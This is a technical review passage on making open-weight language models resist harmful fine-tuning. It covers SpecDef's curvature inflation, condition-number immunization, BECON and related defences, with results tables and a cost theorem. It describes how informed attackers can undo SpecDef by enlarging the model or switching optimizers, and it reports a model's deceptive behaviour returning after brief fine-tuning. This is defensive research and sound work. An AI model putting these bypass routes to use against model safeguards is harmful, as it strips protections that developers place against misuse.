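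The same point may help explain why a developer can improve on filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted this with steps that raised the loss on medical text. To match the loss of an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. Both had missed the same material in ordinary pre-training, so the difference must come from where the extra steps left the weights. Stronger suppression also raised the loss on the data the model was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

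### Resistance close to the released weights

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences. It found that those it tested shape the loss landscape only near the released weights and fail when training differs from what their developers assumed.

Such protection can be narrow. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a reasoning model, QwQ, that had unlearned deceptive behaviour and gone through simulated fine-tuning to keep the behaviour from returning. A detector flagged 2.9% of its answers to new questions after real fine-tuning on ten examples, and 84.2% after 25. Doubling the length of the simulated runs did not prevent this increase.

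These methods predictably protect a model only locally. A developer can simulate only a limited number of fine-tuning runs, each run covers a tiny part of weight space, and the training objective does not control the loss on harmful data elsewhere.

A barrier to gradients also does nothing against changes made without training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports large increases in harmful responses after such changes, even in a model with a self-destructive safeguard.

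## Can steep curvature slow fine-tuning where barriers fail?

A safeguard can slow the recovery of a harmful capability, without blocking the path to it, by giving the loss very steep curvature in one direction. Gradient descent then needs a very small learning rate to stay stable, which slows learning in the other directions too. In tests on language models, fine-tuning collapsed at every learning rate tried once the curvature was high enough. But the safeguard also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and someone who knows about it can restore fast training with modest overhead.

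### How one steep direction slows the others

The toy loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1, and its largest curvature there is a² + b². At a = b = 1 the curvature is 2, so the largest stable learning rate is 1. At a = 100 and b = 0.01, ab is still 1, so the model gives the same outputs, but the curvature is about 10,000 and the largest stable learning rate is about 0.0002.

We can add a third weight, c, that controls a harmful behaviour. It starts at 0 and adds ½(c − 1)² to the loss. With a = b = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves the distance between c and 1 at every step. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the same rate would multiply any small error in b about 5,000-fold per step, and the model would break down. At a safe rate of 0.0001, c needs about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance. The slope for c is the same in both cases, and neither has a barrier.

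But steep curvature slows a task only if the task also requires movement in flatter directions. Raising ab from 1 to 2, for example, requires movement only in the steep direction. Starting from a = 100 and b = 0.01, a single step at a learning rate of 0.0001 doubles b, which completes the task.

The general theory has the same gap. Let S be the largest curvature on the route and D the distance to a solution. Rosati and colleagues, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from two standard results:

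- Gradient descent brings the length of the gradient below ε within (SD/ε)² steps.
- If the loss curves upward everywhere, the fastest method that uses only gradients brings the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2SD²/ε) steps.

Multiplying S by 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100. But both formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps needed, so a particular run may need fewer. Raising the curvature can also shorten the distance, as it did when b had to move only 0.01.

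### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues propose SpecDef, a method that multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number. It then adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds.

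The link to curvature comes from the structure of the Hessian, which has a block for each pair of weight matrices. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any block. In a deep network, some blocks are a product ABC in which B is another of the network's weight matrices. In its simplest form, the bound is

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

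where σ is the largest singular value and the two angles measure how well the most-stretched directions of the matrices line up. For example, if three weights produce the output pqr, the second derivative with respect to p and r is q. Raising q to 1,000 therefore gives the output a curvature of at least 1,000, even if a smaller p keeps the output the same.

If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. This may explain why the choice of matrix mattered. In an eight-billion-weight model, changing a single matrix that carries the output of an attention layer kept harmful responses at 6% or less, but changing a single matrix in the ordinary hidden layers left them at about 55% in some cases.

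Also, the bound applies to the curvature of the network's output, not directly to the curvature of the loss. The researchers argue that the output's curvature largely determines the loss's curvature while the model still fits the data badly. This assumption is reasonable at the start of harmful fine-tuning, when the harmful loss is high, but becomes weaker as the model learns.

### Collapse at every tested learning rate

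Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each. In separate runs, they then fine-tuned the model to relearn hazardous biology that an earlier method had suppressed and to answer harmful requests. As in the relearning comparison, a run ended when the score passed 60% or perplexity on ordinary text doubled. They call the second outcome "divergence" and count it as a success for the safeguard.

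The table shows the average final score over three runs and how many of them diverged. The higher learning rate is 30 times the lower one.

| Multiplier | Biology, lower rate | Biology, higher rate | Harmful answers, lower rate | Harmful answers, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 61.6%, none | 65.1%, none | 61.9%, none | 74.7%, none |
| 1,000 | 42.4%, some | 21.8%, all | 67.4%, some | 24.9%, some |
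| 10,000 | 20.4%, all | 19.0%, all | 61.7%, some | 15.9%, all |
| 1,000,000 | 21.6%, all | 18.4%, all | 4.3%, all | 2.8%, all |

With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually by the first check after ten steps. The harmful-answer results in the middle rows are harder to interpret because the automatic classifier sometimes counted broken text as harmful. Larger models showed the same threshold. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 did not always cause divergence, but 10,000 made every run diverge.

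These runs show instability rather than slow learning, because every learning rate tested was too high for the altered model to train stably. The researchers argue that the stable rates are so low that updates have no effect in limited-precision arithmetic. They tested no lower rates on Llama because even the unprotected model did not reach the target at such rates within 510 steps. But 510 steps is a short run, and raising the curvature can make a low rate more effective.

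Their tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, show this. They started from a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh and tried to restore the style by fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning failed at ordinary learning rates, but at the two lowest rates the style returned about as fully as in the unprotected model. With 100,000, it returned only at the lowest rate. With a million or more, it did not return at any tested rate. A developer therefore has to choose a multiplier large enough that no usable learning rate remains.

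A multiplier that is too small can even help an attacker. With a multiplier of 10 in 20 layers, an ordinary Llama-3-8B reached the biology target in 20 steps instead of 100.

### Optimizers that adjust for curvature

An optimizer that measures curvature could in principle take small steps in steep directions and large steps in flat ones. Rosati and colleagues tested three alternatives to AdamW on the biology task: Sophia and AdaHessian, which estimate the curvature for each weight, and Muon.

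Sophia diverged in every run with a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did so with 10,000. Muon performed best, reaching between 53% and 62% accuracy with a multiplier of 1,000, in fewer steps than on the model without SpecDef. With 100,000 it diverged in every run, but average accuracy had already risen from about 20% to between 33% and 40%, so some of the suppressed knowledge may have returned by then.

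These optimizers don't simply cancel the effect, for two reasons. First, they only approximate the Hessian, and SpecDef puts much of the curvature into interactions between weights, which per-weight estimates leave out. Second, even Newton's method with an exact Hessian slows down when the curvature changes quickly from place to place, and SpecDef often makes it change faster. In a small test where a network had to separate two intertwined spirals of points, accuracy fell from 84% to 62% with KFAC, another curvature-based optimizer, and from 81% to 65% with Adam. Guessing would give about 50%.

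### The cost to ordinary users

SpecDef barely affects a model's performance if nobody fine-tunes it. With multipliers from 1,000 to a billion, scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one point, far less than under TAR.

SpecDef limits the learning rate for all training data, so it blocks a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records as well as someone who wants to remove a model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could tie the large singular values to particular kinds of data.

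### Making only one task steep

Zheng and colleagues' condition-number immunization already targets a single harmful task. It raises the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature for the harmful task and lowers it for the benign one.

For example, suppose the harmful data have curvatures of 4 and 1 along two features, and the benign data have 1 and 4. The ratio of the larger curvature to the smaller is 4 for both. Doubling the scale of the first feature multiplies its curvature by 4. The harmful curvatures become 16 and 1, so their ratio rises to 16, while the benign curvatures become 4 and 4, so their ratio falls to 1. If both datasets had curvatures of 4 and 1, the same change would raise both ratios to 16.

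Zheng and colleagues add two terms, one for each ratio, to the usual loss on the original task. On a linear model of house prices, the harmful ratio rose 19-fold and the benign ratio fell to about a twentieth of its original value. When they used only the term that raises the harmful ratio, that ratio rose 90-fold, but the benign ratio also rose, by a factor of 72.

They also tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer, both image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The stand-in for a harmful task was recognizing car models or the country where someone took a photograph.

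| Classifier and blocked task | Harmful ratio multiplied by | Benign ratio multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2%, 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2%, 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8%, 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8%, 83.2% |

The targeting worked, but the increases are tiny compared with SpecDef's multipliers. The theory's upper bound on the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the ratio, so for ResNet18 it only doubles or triples. The tests also left out attackers who train the whole network, which can change the features and therefore the ratio.

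Nguyen and colleagues found that the method did not work when they adapted it to a language model, Llama-2-7B. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, the model gave harmful responses 27.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a model with ordinary safety training. They point out that a high ratio of largest to smallest curvature is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, because the usual formula gives only an upper limit on training time. In a bowl with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, gradient descent can reach the bottom in one step if it starts directly up the steep side.

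Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. It penalizes how much one small step on harmful data would reduce that loss, which keeps the gradient small. In the same test, the curvature terms alone reduced harmful responses to 20.1%, the flattening term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

The protection wore off when the attacker used only harmful data and trained for longer:

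| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

These figures come from single runs, and RepNoise's low figure at 20 passes was partly luck. Over three runs, RepNoise averaged 32.3% and BECON 25.6%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Unlike SpecDef, BECON left the model able to learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, the protected model was more accurate than the unprotected one on news classification (88.5% against 84.1%) and slightly less accurate on school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%).

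### What it costs to restore fast training

Rosati and colleagues prove that safeguards like SpecDef have a limited price. Their argument has two parts. The first asks what can raise a network's curvature without limit while leaving its outputs almost unchanged. They assume that:

- the network is a chain of weight matrices and activation functions;
- the inputs have a maximum size;
- the activation functions and their first two derivatives amplify their inputs very little.

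Under these assumptions, only a change to the weight matrices can slow fine-tuning. The researchers argue that the result extends to transformers under mild further conditions.

The second part gives the cost of reversing such a change. If M is the largest singular value in the protected network, an informed party can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

with a model at most about k times as large. For M = 1,000,000, doubling the size is enough to bring the largest singular value down to 1,000, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10. The cost is linear in k, but k grows only with the logarithm of M. A developer who squares M, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the k needed to reach the same value.

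The researchers measured this overhead on SmolLM2, a 360-million-weight language model, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. SpecDef itself increased the model to 876 million weights. Restoring fast training then took about 4 times as many weights for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. They report that memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On the eight-billion-weight Llama, they tested the overhead with only one altered layer.

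The tenfold figure, if it holds for larger models, is far below the maximum factor of about 1.5 million that a perfect trap could impose for Llama 3.1 8B.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the work an attacker must do, not a lower one. The researchers think that methods requiring less work are unlikely in general, but they acknowledge that SpecDef is not designed to hide its changes, so undoing them may take less work than the theorem's limit.

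### Does the theorem cover every landscape method?

Rosati and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that raise the largest curvature as far as the developer likes and keep the model's outputs almost the same. They sometimes describe the result more broadly, as a limit on any safeguard that works by slowing fine-tuning.

The curvature result doesn't cover several kinds of safeguard. Bad local minima and plateaus can hinder training without high curvature. Filtering the pre-training data changes what the model has to learn. Unlearning methods deliberately change the model's outputs, so they don't meet the condition that outputs stay the same.

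The researchers' own measurements support this narrower reading. In models protected by earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise, the weight matrices had singular values much like those of the unprotected model, so these methods did not work by raising the curvature as SpecDef does. The researchers suspect that the earlier methods create flat regions for particular data, and write that their own framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

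The first part of the proof shows that inputs and activation functions can contribute only a limited amount of curvature. But a developer needs only enough curvature to make fine-tuning impractical, and the theorem does not establish whether a limited amount could be enough.

So the theorem rules out one family of methods as a defence against informed attackers. The evidence against plateaus and other traps is that they failed in experiments, so a future method could in principle do better.

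### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for preventing accidents, not for stopping determined attackers. It could, for example, prevent a user from accidentally removing a model's refusals, or a model from learning unsafe behaviour that its training happens to reward.

Someone who fine-tunes a strongly protected model with ordinary settings breaks it within a few steps and notices, but an informed attacker can get a working model at several times the usual cost. The researchers accept that this would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

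But SpecDef prevents accidents by preventing all fine-tuning, so a user whose data contain a few harmful examples doesn't get the safe, adapted model that BECON aims to provide. Everyone who wants to adapt the model has a legitimate reason to want the safeguard removed. Once one of them publishes a version that trains normally, anyone who downloads it also loses the protection against accidents. SpecDef therefore suits models that people are meant to run but not adapt, though allowing adaptation is much of the reason for releasing weights.
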